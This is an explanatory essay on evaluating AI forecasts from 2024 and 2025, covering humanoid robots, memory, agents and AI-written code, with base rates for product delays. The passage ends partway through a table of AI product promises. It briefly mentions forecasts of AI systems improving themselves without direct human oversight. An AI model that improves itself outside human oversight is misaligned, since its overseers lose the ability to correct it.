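# How to judge near-term AI forecasts: the 2025 predictions for humanoid robots, persistent memory, web agents and self-improvement

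## What was predicted for 2025, and by whom

A technology forecast is a statement about what a technology will be able to do, or how widely people will use it, by a later date. Near-term forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) cover roughly the next one to three years. Investors use them to value shares, and employers use them to plan hiring. People can also check them after a year or two, provided they were specific enough to be proved wrong.

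Four such forecasts drew wide attention around the start of 2025. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected thousands of humanoid robots to be doing useful work. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI's chief executive, expected assistants with persistent memory, the ability to keep and use information from earlier sessions. OpenAI expected agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Many of the tasks its leaders had in mind require a web agent, which operates a browser or computer. Several company leaders expected AI to start helping build better AI. The most extreme version of this idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors with little or no human work.

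### The forecasts in the speakers' own words

Retellings altered several of these forecasts, so it helps to go back to where each speaker made them. Musk spoke on Tesla's results call of 29 January 2025; Steiner (2025) printed the transcript in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, the owner of Facebook, spoke the same day on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), made his forecast in "Reflections", a post on his blog. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, made his in a conversation at Davos, which Axios reported in *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025).

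Suleyman made two forecasts on stage in October 2024, which appear in the transcript of the Masters of Scale podcast episode *Is AI a new species?* Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes his remark about "near-infinite" memory from an interview with Times Techies. He gave the interview on a visit to India that began on 6 November 2024, according to Microsoft (2024).

| Forecast | Speaker and date | Quotation | What the speaker promised | By when | Source |
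|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | Elon Musk, Tesla, 29 January 2025 | "Will we succeed in making several thousand? Yes, I think we will." | Several thousand Optimus robots, doing useful things | End of 2025 | Steiner |
| Persistent memory | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, October 2024 | "I'm really confident 2025 memory is done, permanent memory" | An assistant that can pick up a conversation from weeks before | 2025 | Masters of Scale |
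| Persistent memory | Mustafa Suleyman, November 2024 | "prototypes that we've been working on that have near infinite memory" | An assistant that does not forget | No date in the quoted words; retellings give 2025 | Fanatical Futurist |
| Agents | Sam Altman, OpenAI, 6 January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Agents that materially change what companies produce | 2025 | Altman |
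| Agents | Kevin Weil, OpenAI, 21 January 2025 | "ChatGPT doing things in the real world for you" | Chores such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations | 2025 | Axios |
| Self-improvement | Mustafa Suleyman, October 2024 | "In 2025, teams will start experimenting with that" | Experiments with AI that improves itself without direct human oversight | 2025 | Masters of Scale |
| Self-improvement | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, 29 January 2025 | "the year when it becomes possible to build an AI engineering agent" | An agent about as good as a mid-level engineer, useful for AI research | 2025 | Meta |

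Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025. Musk thought the company would probably miss that figure but make several thousand, and he was "confident" that those would do useful things by the end of the year. He did not define "useful". He also gave a reason to doubt the timing when he said that Tesla's engineers had to design every motor, actuator (the part that moves a joint) and sensor themselves, because they had found none on the market that suited a humanoid robot.

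In his October remark on memory, Suleyman explained how it would work. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, could already retrieve and cite web pages, and he expected the same method to work on a person's past conversations, documents, email and calendar. "Near-infinite" memory that "just doesn't forget" is a much larger promise than that fairly modest piece of engineering, and the words quoted from the November interview describe prototypes and give no date. Fanatical Futurist supplied the year 2025 in its own sentence and added an "infinite context window", which is a different claim, since the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at one time. News Minimalist's *Microsoft AI CEO unveils plans for near-infinite memory technology by 2025*, a summary of a Times of India article, says only that Microsoft was "aiming for a breakthrough" by then.

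The two OpenAI statements differ in scope and confidence. Altman wrote that the output of companies "may" change materially. Weil said "no question" about smaller tasks, filling in forms and booking restaurant tables, but he gave the year in a separate, softer sentence that began "I think". Axios' newsletter combined the two as "likely as soon as this year". Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, went further than either Altman or Weil. He told Axios at Davos, in a conversation reported in another of its newsletters, that the chief executives attending were the last who would manage only human beings, but he gave no year.

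Company leaders did not all agree about agents, either. Suleyman told the Masters of Scale audience that agents worked perhaps 50 to 60% of the time and needed to reach about 99%, which was "a few years away". In his essay on the year ahead, *Agents of action*, he called the same ability "right around the corner", though he still saw "many formidable hurdles". Altman wrote in February 2025 that people would mostly spend that year as they had spent 2024.

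Both self-improvement forecasts are weaker than their reputation. Suleyman predicted only that teams would begin experiments, and he described self-improvement as a danger to watch. Zuckerberg predicted in the January call that it would become possible to build an AI engineer, and that whichever company did so first could use it to advance its AI research. Fortune (2025) reported that he had already said "Probably in 2025" on Joe Rogan's podcast. But he added later in the call that he did not expect an AI engineer to be "extremely widely deployed" that year, according to Investment Wiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2024 Q4*. Neither man estimated AI research acceleration, meaning how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help.

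### Who forecasts, and what a mistake costs them

Everyone in the table leads a company, or a large part of one, that sells or plans to sell what they made predictions about. Their statements are vendor forecasts, meaning predictions about a product or capability by someone who gains if others believe them. The gains can be large. Musk told investors that he saw a path to Tesla being worth more than the next five companies combined, overwhelmingly because of self-driving cars and humanoid robots. Meta planned to spend $60–65 billion on capital projects in 2025 and had to justify this to shareholders. The Edge Singapore reported that Meta's shares rose 4.5% in extended trading after its quarterly results, though investors were reacting to the full set of figures as well as to Zuckerberg's predictions. Deccan Herald reported Altman's forecast alongside AI companies' search for products that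 would repay their investment.

The penalty for a miss is smaller and comes later. Both results calls opened with a legal caution that actual results might differ materially, and Meta also said it had no obligation to update its statements. Misses do hurt reputations, and Musk acknowledged on his company's call that people had likened him to the boy who cried wolf. Still, company leaders know things that outsiders don't, such as what the prototypes can do and how much money is behind them, and a reader who discards every vendor forecast loses that information.

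Market analysts work for banks, brokers and research firms, and mostly forecast sales, costs and share prices. They treat AI's abilities as one input among many. For example, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, analysts suggested that Meta might learn from it and cut its own costs, according to Fortune (2025). Analysts can lose clients when they are wrong, and being wrong alone usually hurts them more than being wrong along with everyone else, which pulls their estimates towards the consensus.

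Researchers risk losing the respect of colleagues who understand the subject, which encourages caution in print. But they also benefit when their field seems about to matter, because that attracts funding and students. A researcher who works for an AI company and holds its shares is in much the same position as its chief executive. Well-known sceptics have a stake too, since conceding that a technology works hurts a public reputation built on doubting it.

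Independent forecasters have no product to sell and usually no position in the field to defend. Many post probabilities on public platforms such as Metaculus, which scores each forecast once the outcome is known. Being accurate improves their reputation and sometimes wins them prize money, while errors publicly hurt their reputation. However, they rarely see unreleased products, and they can only answer questions that someone has written.

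Knowing a forecaster's incentives helps a reader guess in which direction an error would lie. It does not establish that there is one.

### The basic concepts

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. Before studying the plans, a sensible customer checks the base rate, which is how often similar events happened in the past. If two of the last ten kitchens on the street were ready on time, the base rate is 20%.

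The ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. Choosing that class takes judgement, because the customer could count every kitchen on the street or only this builder's. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer examples. Suleyman reasoned this way about agents when he compared them with speech recognition, which he said took 15 or 20 years to become reliable enough for everyday use. He named his reference class, though it contained only one case.

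Trend extrapolation means projecting a repeatedly measured quantity forward at its past rate of change, with a stated range of error. Applied to a child's growth, it predicts next year's height quite well but greatly overestimates height thirty years later. Altman offered an AI version in February 2025, when he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he wrote that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. Even over a full 18 months, his rule gives a fall of only about 32-fold. The fall he cited was almost five times as large, and a careful extrapolation would have to include that difference in its range of error.

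Musk's growth rates for Optimus were ambitions with no measured series behind them. He hoped to raise output tenfold each year but allowed that Tesla might manage only "a half order of magnitude", a factor of about 3.2. He then used a factor of five as an illustration and said it would lead to 100 million robots a year before very long. Starting from 5,000 robots, reaching that level would take a little over six years at fivefold growth and between eight and nine years at half an order of magnitude.

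None of the statements in the table came with a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. For a bet on a white Christmas, the rule would say whether a single flake counts and where it has to fall. Several thousand robots is nearly checkable, but "useful things" can't be checked until someone specifies the work.

A probability forecast assigns a number to an outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain. One dry day does not refute it, but out of a hundred days with that forecast, about seventy should be wet. A large departure from seventy would show that the forecaster's probabilities are inaccurate. The 2025 forecasters used words like "may", "probably", "confident" and "no question" instead of numbers. Altman's "may" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, so it is hard to count any outcome against him.

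### What makes a forecast hype

A forecast is hyped when the speaker expresses more certainty, an earlier date or a wider scope than the evidence available at the time supports. This definition is more useful than treating "hype" as a synonym for "false", as people often do. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and announces that she will win has overclaimed, even if she wins. Because hyped forecasts can come true and careful ones can fail, the outcome alone can't show that a forecast was hype. A critic has to examine what the speaker knew when making it.

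Suleyman's remark on self-improvement is a good example of a forecast that someone else exaggerated. He had said that there was very little recursive self-improvement, if any, and that teams would start experimenting with it in 2025. Marketing AI Institute's *Microsoft AI CEO* said that AI able to improve itself could arrive as soon as 2025, that AI systems would soon find and fix their own weaknesses, and that when Suleyman talks about the future of AI, "it's not speculation—it's a roadmap". The interview supports none of these claims, so even if such systems had appeared the following month, the article would have been right only by luck.

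### The order of the steps

To judge a forecast, the judge first turns it into a question with a date and a resolution criterion, since nobody can estimate the chance of something undefined. The judge then finds a base rate, which for an announced product is the share of similar products that arrived on time. If someone has measured the relevant ability repeatedly, the judge can extrapolate the trend and adjust the estimate up or down. The judge considers the forecaster's evidence, such as a demonstration or a test score, only after these steps, because people who see a striking video first tend to overlook base rates and trends. Finally, the judge adjusts the estimate for the forecaster's record and can then compare it with what happened to the robots, the assistants, the agents and the attempts at self-improvement.

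## Turning a prediction into a question with a checkable answer

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would soon write 90% of the code. The forecast included a number and a date, but people still argue about whether it came true, mostly because Amodei never said whose code he meant or how to count it.

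### The exact words

The first step is to find what the speaker said. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), a transcript dated 10 March, Amodei said that "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". On timing, he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all" of the code. He then added that a programmer would still have to specify what the app is for, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

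Journalists altered the forecast within days. Fortune (2025) widened its subject to "all the code produced". The business magazine Entrepreneur dropped the "may" and reported that Amodei had predicted AI would write every line within a year. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) described the forecast as "up to 90%" within "six to nine months". That version gives Amodei three extra months, and almost any figure would satisfy it, because "up to 90%" includes 5%.

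Hedges should be marked because they determine what would count as a miss. Because the twelve-month half of Amodei's forecast uses "may", nothing that happened by March 2026 could refute it, so he gets no credit for it either. The word "first" also matters, because a single agent in the workforce would be enough to make Altman's forecast about the first agents true.

"I think we'll be there" is firmer, and a judge can try to put a number on it. The AI safety group Redwood Research did so in October 2025, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It assumed Amodei saw even odds of reaching 90% within four and a half months, the middle of his range, and read him as about 65% confident of reaching it within six. On that reading, a miss is not surprising, because about one in three such forecasts should fail.

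### What the question has to fix

A checkable question states its subject, quantity, date, place and source of the answer. Amodei gave a quantity and a date, 10 September 2025 at the latest. He didn't specify the place, so "the code" could mean code at Anthropic, at software companies or everywhere. It was also unclear whether the subject included the large amount of code that programmers run once and throw away, or code that an AI drafted and a person rewrote. He named no source, and nobody was measuring the share across the industry at the time.

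Redwood Research filled these gaps with a rule that is a good model, except that it came after the deadline. The rule counted code at Anthropic of the kind that human employees sometimes write or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they commit to the company's repositories (its shared stores of code). It excluded code that models generate during their own training, synthetic data, and probably one-off scripts that nobody merges into the shared code. It included code for things that employees would once have skipped but now build because AI labour is cheap, such as web pages for viewing experimental results.

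Other choices were possible. Here are four questions that someone could have written in March 2025, with the answers at the deadline and now.

| Does AI write at least 90% of... | 10 September 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| all new code by professional programmers, worldwide? | No | No |
| the code merged at Anthropic? | No | Yes, by the company's own count |
| all useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once? | Possibly | Very probably |
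| the code merged at Anthropic, counting only what no person rewrote? | No | Unknown |

### The evidence for each answer

The worldwide question has the clearest answer, though its data is the worst. Soon after the six months ran out, the technology news site The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but better sources point the same way. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that, on average, they estimated AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. Even by that generous definition, the share was less than half of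 what Amodei predicted. Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) puts the figure at Google at only "nearly half" in late 2025.

None of these people measured all the world's code, but a rough measure is enough when the true value is far from the threshold. The same is true for late 2026. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) puts the share far below the 90% in Amodei's forecast, citing a survey by JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. The survey also found that 90% of developers use AI coding agents every week, and a careless judge could easily mistake that figure for the share of code written by AI.

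The change was much faster at Anthropic. Claude's share of the company's merged code was "in the low single digits" before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google had reported in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code. It's hard to believe that Anthropic's engineers were using AI that much less than Google's, so the two companies were probably counting different things. Redwood Research estimated that by October 2025 AI was writing around half of Anthropic's merged lines, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Outsiders can't check this estimate because it drew partly on private conversations with employees, but if the figure had been 90% across the company, Anthropic would have had strong reason to publish it.

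In May 2026, Anthropic said that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code. At around the same time, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on a podcast, as Thubron reported in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*. Both figures can be true, but only the lower one came with a stated measure. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic then said that Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company never defined a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. If it is a set of changes, the share of lines could be somewhat different. Still, the forecast most likely came true at Anthropic, at most a year or so after the latest date Amodei gave.

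The prediction comes closer to being true if throwaway scripts count. Redwood Research thought in October 2025 that the AI-written share of all useful code at Anthropic was already "probably closer to 90% than 50%", though hard to measure. That share has presumably risen since, as has the AI-written share of merged code.

His prediction does worse if the question requires that no person rewrote the code. If AI wrote only about half of the merged lines at the deadline, the AI-written lines that people left unchanged can't have been more than about half, which settles the question against him. That argument no longer works for 2026, and the company has not said how much of Claude's code goes into production without human edits. Google's figures don't help. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quoted by Al-Sibai in *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated*, says they cover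 code that engineers have "reviewed and accepted", and an engineer can accept a draft after changing most of it.

The best outside evidence is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which studied 300 million work events, such as code submissions and calendar entries, at 718 firms. It compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, a larger share of code updates needed revision and reviews took longer. So a good deal of rewriting goes on, but AI may be doing some of it, and the study doesn't give the missing percentage.

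### Narrowing the claim, and stretching it

Amodei narrowed his account of the forecast as its deadline passed. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, a range that includes both a clear miss and a hit. Some weeks later he told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood Research, which collected these remarks, noted that journalists understandably repeated the first answer and not the correction.

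Almost any forecast of this kind comes true if you narrow its subject enough. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. His claim is some evidence of what the tools could do for an expert who builds them, but it doesn't show that a forecast about "the code" in general came true.

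There is a little support in the transcript for reading the forecast as being only about Anthropic, because Amodei introduced it with "what we are finding". But he was answering a question about employment in general, and went on to say that AI would eventually do everything humans can in every industry. Redwood Research called the company-only reading charitable, which seems right. A judge may use it, but only as a second question, with its own verdict reported next to the verdict on the broader one.

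Critics can also cheat, by waiting for the outcome and then choosing the strictest reading available. Amodei complained in September that people considered his forecast false because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers, which he had never predicted. When he made the forecast at the Council, he also listed the work that programmers would still do, and said that their productivity would probably rise for as long as they did it. A critic who insists that "writing" code excludes any later human edit has a slightly better case, but few people in the audience would have taken Amodei to mean that. It would also be unfair to hold him to three months when he said three to six.

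Writing the question before anyone knows the answer avoids both faults. If the answer is already known, the judge can list the ways a reasonable listener might have understood the forecast when it was made, and give a verdict on each. Judged this way, Amodei's forecast was wrong about programming in general. It was also wrong about merged code at his own company by the date he gave, though much less wrong than a forecast that the share written by AI there would stay in single digits.

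### The stages of arrival

Forecasts about products are also hard to check, because verbs like "arrive", "launch" and "have" can refer to any of several stages. Each stage needs its own test.

| Stage | Test |
|---|---|
| Prototype | The developer has a version that does the task at least once under its own conditions |
| Public demonstration | Outsiders have watched it do the task and know how much people helped |
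| Limited preview | Some outsiders can use it, but the developer chooses them |
| General availability | Any customer in a stated market can get it without a waiting list |
| Reliable performance | It completes a stated task in ordinary use at a stated success rate |
| Wide use | A stated number or share of people or firms use it regularly |

Google's releases in October 2026 show how much the release stage matters when judging a forecast. At the start of the month, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and began giving it to trusted cybersecurity defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Everyone else would get it later, starting with developers who pay to build on Google's models and subscribers to its Ultra plan. That day, "Google has released Argon" was true only if a limited preview counted as a release. Later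 that month, Pichai described heavy use of Argon by developers, while a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was to go first to selected cybersecurity experts, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A forecast that "Google's best model" would be available by the end of October could have been judged true or false, depending on which model and release stage counted.

Suleyman said that prototypes with near-infinite memory already existed. Even if he was right, his remark did not commit Microsoft to anything at a later stage.

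Products don't always pass through the stages in order. Coding agents reached wide use while reviewers were still sending back a growing share of code updates. A forecaster may therefore be right about wide use but wrong about reliability, so the two need separate questions.

### When the measure disappears

Even a carefully worded question can fail if its answer depends on a rating that someone may stop publishing. This happened in a survey of forecasts for 2025 run by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and analysed by the research group Epoch AI. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI graded its models' dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave the probability that the grade for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds, would rise from medium to high, and the median answer was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so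 the organisers could not mark the question yes or no.

They had chosen the date, the threshold and the source sensibly, but they had no fallback in case OpenAI dropped the measure. They could have said that the last published grade would stand, which is simple but favours "no". They could have named judges to apply OpenAI's old definition of "high" to its newest model, though this would have taken more work and caused some argument. Or they could have announced in advance that the question would be void. Voiding isn't always neutral, because a company may be more inclined to drop a measure that is about to embarrass it. There is no evidence that this was OpenAI's reason, but any question has this weakness if the forecast's subject controls the answer.

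A measure can also change while keeping its name. The same survey asked about OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, respondents saw a starting score of about 25% from OpenAI's own testing, but the final score came from Epoch AI, whose tests of the same model had given about 19%. For AI companies' total revenue, respondents started from $4.7 billion a year, which included an August figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A question writer can avoid these problems by naming the version of the test, who runs it and the date of the baseline.

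The share of code that AI writes may stop being reported, as the persuasion grade did. Google reported 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Pichai said in an interview that autumn that the percentage was no longer a meaningful measure, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*. He has a point, since AI now influences nearly every line the company ships. But anyone who asked in April whether AI would write 90% of Google's new code by December might now never get an answer. It would have been better to ask whether Google would report 90% by December, because the answer would be no if the company published no figure.

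## How often announced products arrive on time

When a company publicly promises a product for the autumn, anyone can look up how similar promises turned out. Such a promise is called a preannouncement, and its slippage is the time between the promised date and the actual release. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao measured slippage for 123 software products from 1985 to 1995. Their data are old but a good place to start, because they show the full spread of delays, not just an average.

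| Slippage | Share of products | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 53% | 53% |
| 3 to 6 months | 25% | 78% |
| 6 to 9 months | 10% | 88% |
| 9 to 12 months | 6% | 94% |
| A year or more | 6% | 100% |

The first row includes the 5% of products that came out early. The mean slippage was 3.5 months.

A program promised for 30 September has about a 53% chance of shipping by the end of December and a 78% chance by the end of March, if it behaves like these products. Of these products, 47% had still not shipped three months after their promised date, 22% after six months, 12% after nine and 6% after twelve. Roughly half of the outstanding products shipped each quarter, so the chance that a product has still not shipped *t* months after its promised date is close to (1/2)^(*t*/3). That formula gives 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% after three, six, nine and twelve months.

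On these figures, a product that is six months late is no more likely to ship in the next quarter than it was on the day of its original deadline.

Products announced further ahead did not tend to have longer delays either. The correlation between lead time and delay was 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is surprising, since a distant plan has more time to go wrong. Perhaps firms that announced early also allowed themselves more slack. This result gives no grounds for adding extra months to a promised date just because it is far off.

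### Products that never ship

The products in this count were sold in boxes, on disks. The list came from a newsletter editor, who may have favoured products that readers were asking about. A larger problem is that cancelled products are missing. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan's *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* describes the 123 as key products that firms "announced before introduction", so all of them apparently reached the market.

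Kickstarter, a website where people pay for products before anyone has made them, gives some idea of how often promised products never arrive. Mollick, in *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, surveyed 47,188 backers and estimated that about 9% of funded projects never deliver, with a possible range of 5% to 14%. The true figure could be higher, because another 18.8% of backers were still waiting and hopeful, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *9% of Kickstarter projects fail*.

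If 9% of announced software also never ships, the chance of release within three months of the promised date falls from 53% to 48%, and within six months from 78% to 71%. The chances fall much more for products that are already very late. About 44% of products still missing after three months would ship in the next quarter, compared with only 27% of those missing after nine months. About six in ten of those missing after a year would never ship. The rule that half of the outstanding products arrive each quarter is therefore reasonable for a product that is a few months late but too optimistic for one that is a year late.

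A 9% failure rate may be too low for software. Wu and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, which found that developers cancelled more than 30% before completion. Many of those projects were presumably unannounced internal systems, and companies probably wait to announce a product until they are fairly sure of it. If we take 30% as a pessimistic limit, the chance of release within three months would be 37%.

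### Other reference classes

Three other counts can be compared with the first. Wu and colleagues surveyed marketing executives at computer hardware, software and telecommunications firms around 2000 to 2004 about the latest product each had announced in advance. Grewal, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Delayed Games on Steam*, tracked the release dates video game developers posted on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, from January 2016 to April 2020. Mollick (2014), in *Dynamics of Crowdfunding*, checked design and technology projects on Kickstarter that had promised delivery before July 2012.

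| Count | Cases | Met the date | Delay of the late ones | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 113 products | About 30% | Mean 9.3 weeks | Relies on what executives reported |
| Grewal and colleagues | 19,421 games with an exact date | 52% | Median 14 days | Omits games that never came out |
| Mollick | 381 projects | 25% | Mean 2.4 months so far | A third had not delivered when he counted |

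About 8% of games with an exact release date were more than three months late, against 47% in the older count of software from the 1980s and 1990s. The two figures are not directly comparable, because developers often put a date on a game's shop page when the game is nearly finished. Some developers also moved their dates to stay on Steam's list of upcoming games, until Steam's owner began to control date changes in August 2019. Even so, the share of games that slipped rose from 28% in 2016 to more than half from 2018 onwards.

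Grewal and colleagues also counted vaguer promises, which are closer to the ones AI companies make. Developers who named only a month and year met their target 69% of the time, and those who named only a year met it 67% of the time. Those who named a quarter, such as "Q3 2018", met it 44% of the time. The difference seems to come from when they made the promise. Developers who named a year typically did so after that year had begun, while those who named a quarter typically did so 39 days before it started. Anyone judging a promise of "coming this year" should therefore check how late in the year it was made.

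For physical products, the Kickstarter projects are a better guide than software. Larger projects were later, as were those that raised much more than they had asked for. A project that raised ten times its goal was half as likely to have delivered by any given time as one that just met its goal. Creators of the best-funded projects blamed manufacturing, shipping, certification and changes of scale, all of which robot makers also face. *After the Campaign* (Mollick and Kuppuswamy, 2014), a later survey of project creators, found that those who had a complete schedule before asking for money were late less often.

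Outsiders can see some of the features that lengthen a delay. Wu and colleagues found that products slipped longer when they were more innovative, or when they were announced to answer or pre-empt a rival. Slippage was shorter at firms whose departments worked well together and whose top managers insisted on punctuality. It was also somewhat shorter at firms that dominated their markets, though the evidence for that was weaker. Products that would replace one the firm already sold slipped further, perhaps because managers preferred the safe income from the existing product. Wu and colleagues had expected firms to hurry such products, since customers would stop buying the old one.

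Averages can hide the worst cases. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) examines 5,392 information technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean project cost 1.8 times its estimate. A few extreme overruns produced the difference, including a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that large overruns follow a power law, under which the chance of exceeding a given overrun falls much more slowly than under a bell curve. Their estimated exponent implies that about 41% of projects that cost at least twice their budget cost at least four times as much as budgeted, and about 16% cost at least eight times as much.

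Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the same kind of tail in schedules, for the projects where they had the data. If AI products behave like this, each halving of the number still outstanding would take longer than the last, rather than one quarter every time. That is even before counting cancellations, which they also had to leave out.

The projects in Flyvbjerg's broader database, more than 16,000 ranging from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants, have a far worse record. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of them exceeded their budget, their schedule or both. Only 0.5% met both and also delivered the promised benefits, according to an interview with Flyvbjerg on Thought Economics. These figures are a reasonable guide to a promise to build a giant data centre, but much too pessimistic for a new button in a chatbot. They also combine cost with time,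 so the share that missed only the date must be lower than 91.5%.

### Why firms name dates they miss

People can miss a date they sincerely expected to meet. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will. When predicting, they picture a plan unfolding, pay little attention to how earlier tasks went, and explain past delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant. In an experiment from that year, 37 psychology students expected to take an average of 34 days to finish their theses but took 56. Even their estimates for how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible averaged 49 days.

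Experts also underestimate how long their projects will take, including experts on judgement. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the most experienced member how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

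The expert had known the better answer but hadn't thought to use it. His first guess came from what psychologists call the inside view, which starts from the details of the project at hand, and his second came from the outside view, which starts from the results of similar projects. Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing the class is harder when the technology is new and unfamiliar, as it often is in AI.

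He also separates honest optimism from what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners understate costs and overstate benefits to get a project approved. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. The outside view counters both because it doesn't rely on what planners say about their own project.

Companies can benefit from announcing an early date even when they doubt they will meet it. Bayus and his co-authors built a model in which a firm announces a product to discourage rivals from developing their own. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* examines when an established firm would do this. The answer depends on how well the firm can predict the market and how much it gains from customers' early interest. A firm that predicts badly and gains little does best to announce a product it may not intend to develop. If it predicts well but gains little, it does better to keep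 quiet, because rivals may take its silence as a sign that the market is poor. A firm that predicts well and gains a lot announces its plans truthfully.

Other models are about customers. In Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), *Vaporware*, buyers can take an existing product now or wait for a new one whose quality only its maker knows. If the firm had just one product to sell, it would always promise high quality, and buyers would learn nothing from the promise. If it has a second product to come, lying about the first hurts later sales, because disappointed buyers think less of the firm's research and fewer of them wait next time. Suppose half of all firms produce something good 80% of the time, and the other half 20% of the time. Before seeing any of a firm's products, buyers would put the chance of a good one at 50%. They would raise it to 68% after one good product, or lower it to 32%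 after one poor one. In the model, firms with strong research admit to a poor product while weaker firms lie, because strong firms are more likely to have something good to sell next time and so care more about being believed.

Wu and colleagues found longer delays when announcements were aimed at rivals, which fits these models. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a firm hurrying to answer a competitor announces something half-finished and honestly misjudges the work. Under either explanation, an announcement made days after a rival's launch deserves a later expected date.

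The business researchers Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied more than 450 listed firms that delayed products between 1987 and 2003. The firms lost about 12% of their shareholder value, on average, when they announced the delay, according to Georgia Tech's *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches*. An earlier study by the pair, of 101 firms, put the loss at 5.25%. These losses may be one reason companies prefer vague phrases such as "in the coming weeks".

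### Thirteen promises about AI

A short list of AI products illustrates the method. To be included, a product had to come from a large AI developer that publicly gave a release period in 2024 or 2025, either in an announcement or through one of its leaders. The period had to end by the close of 2025, and both the promise and the outcome had to be well known. The list is not a random sample, and famous delays are easier to remember than routine launches. The results are as of 31 December 2025.

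| Product | Promise | Release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: first Apple Intelligence features | June 2024, for autumn 2024 | October 2024 | On time |
| Apple: ChatGPT inside Siri | June 2024, for 2024 | December 2024 | On time |
| Apple: a more personal Siri | June 2024, within about a year | None | At least six months late |
| OpenAI: Sora, a video generator | March 2024, for 2024 | December 2024 | On time |
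| OpenAI: Advanced Voice Mode | May 2024, first users by late June | End of July 2024 | A month late |
| OpenAI: Media Manager, for creators who want their work left out of training | May 2024, "by 2025" | None | Missing |
| OpenAI: the model o3-mini | December 2024, for about the end of January | 31 January 2025 | On time |
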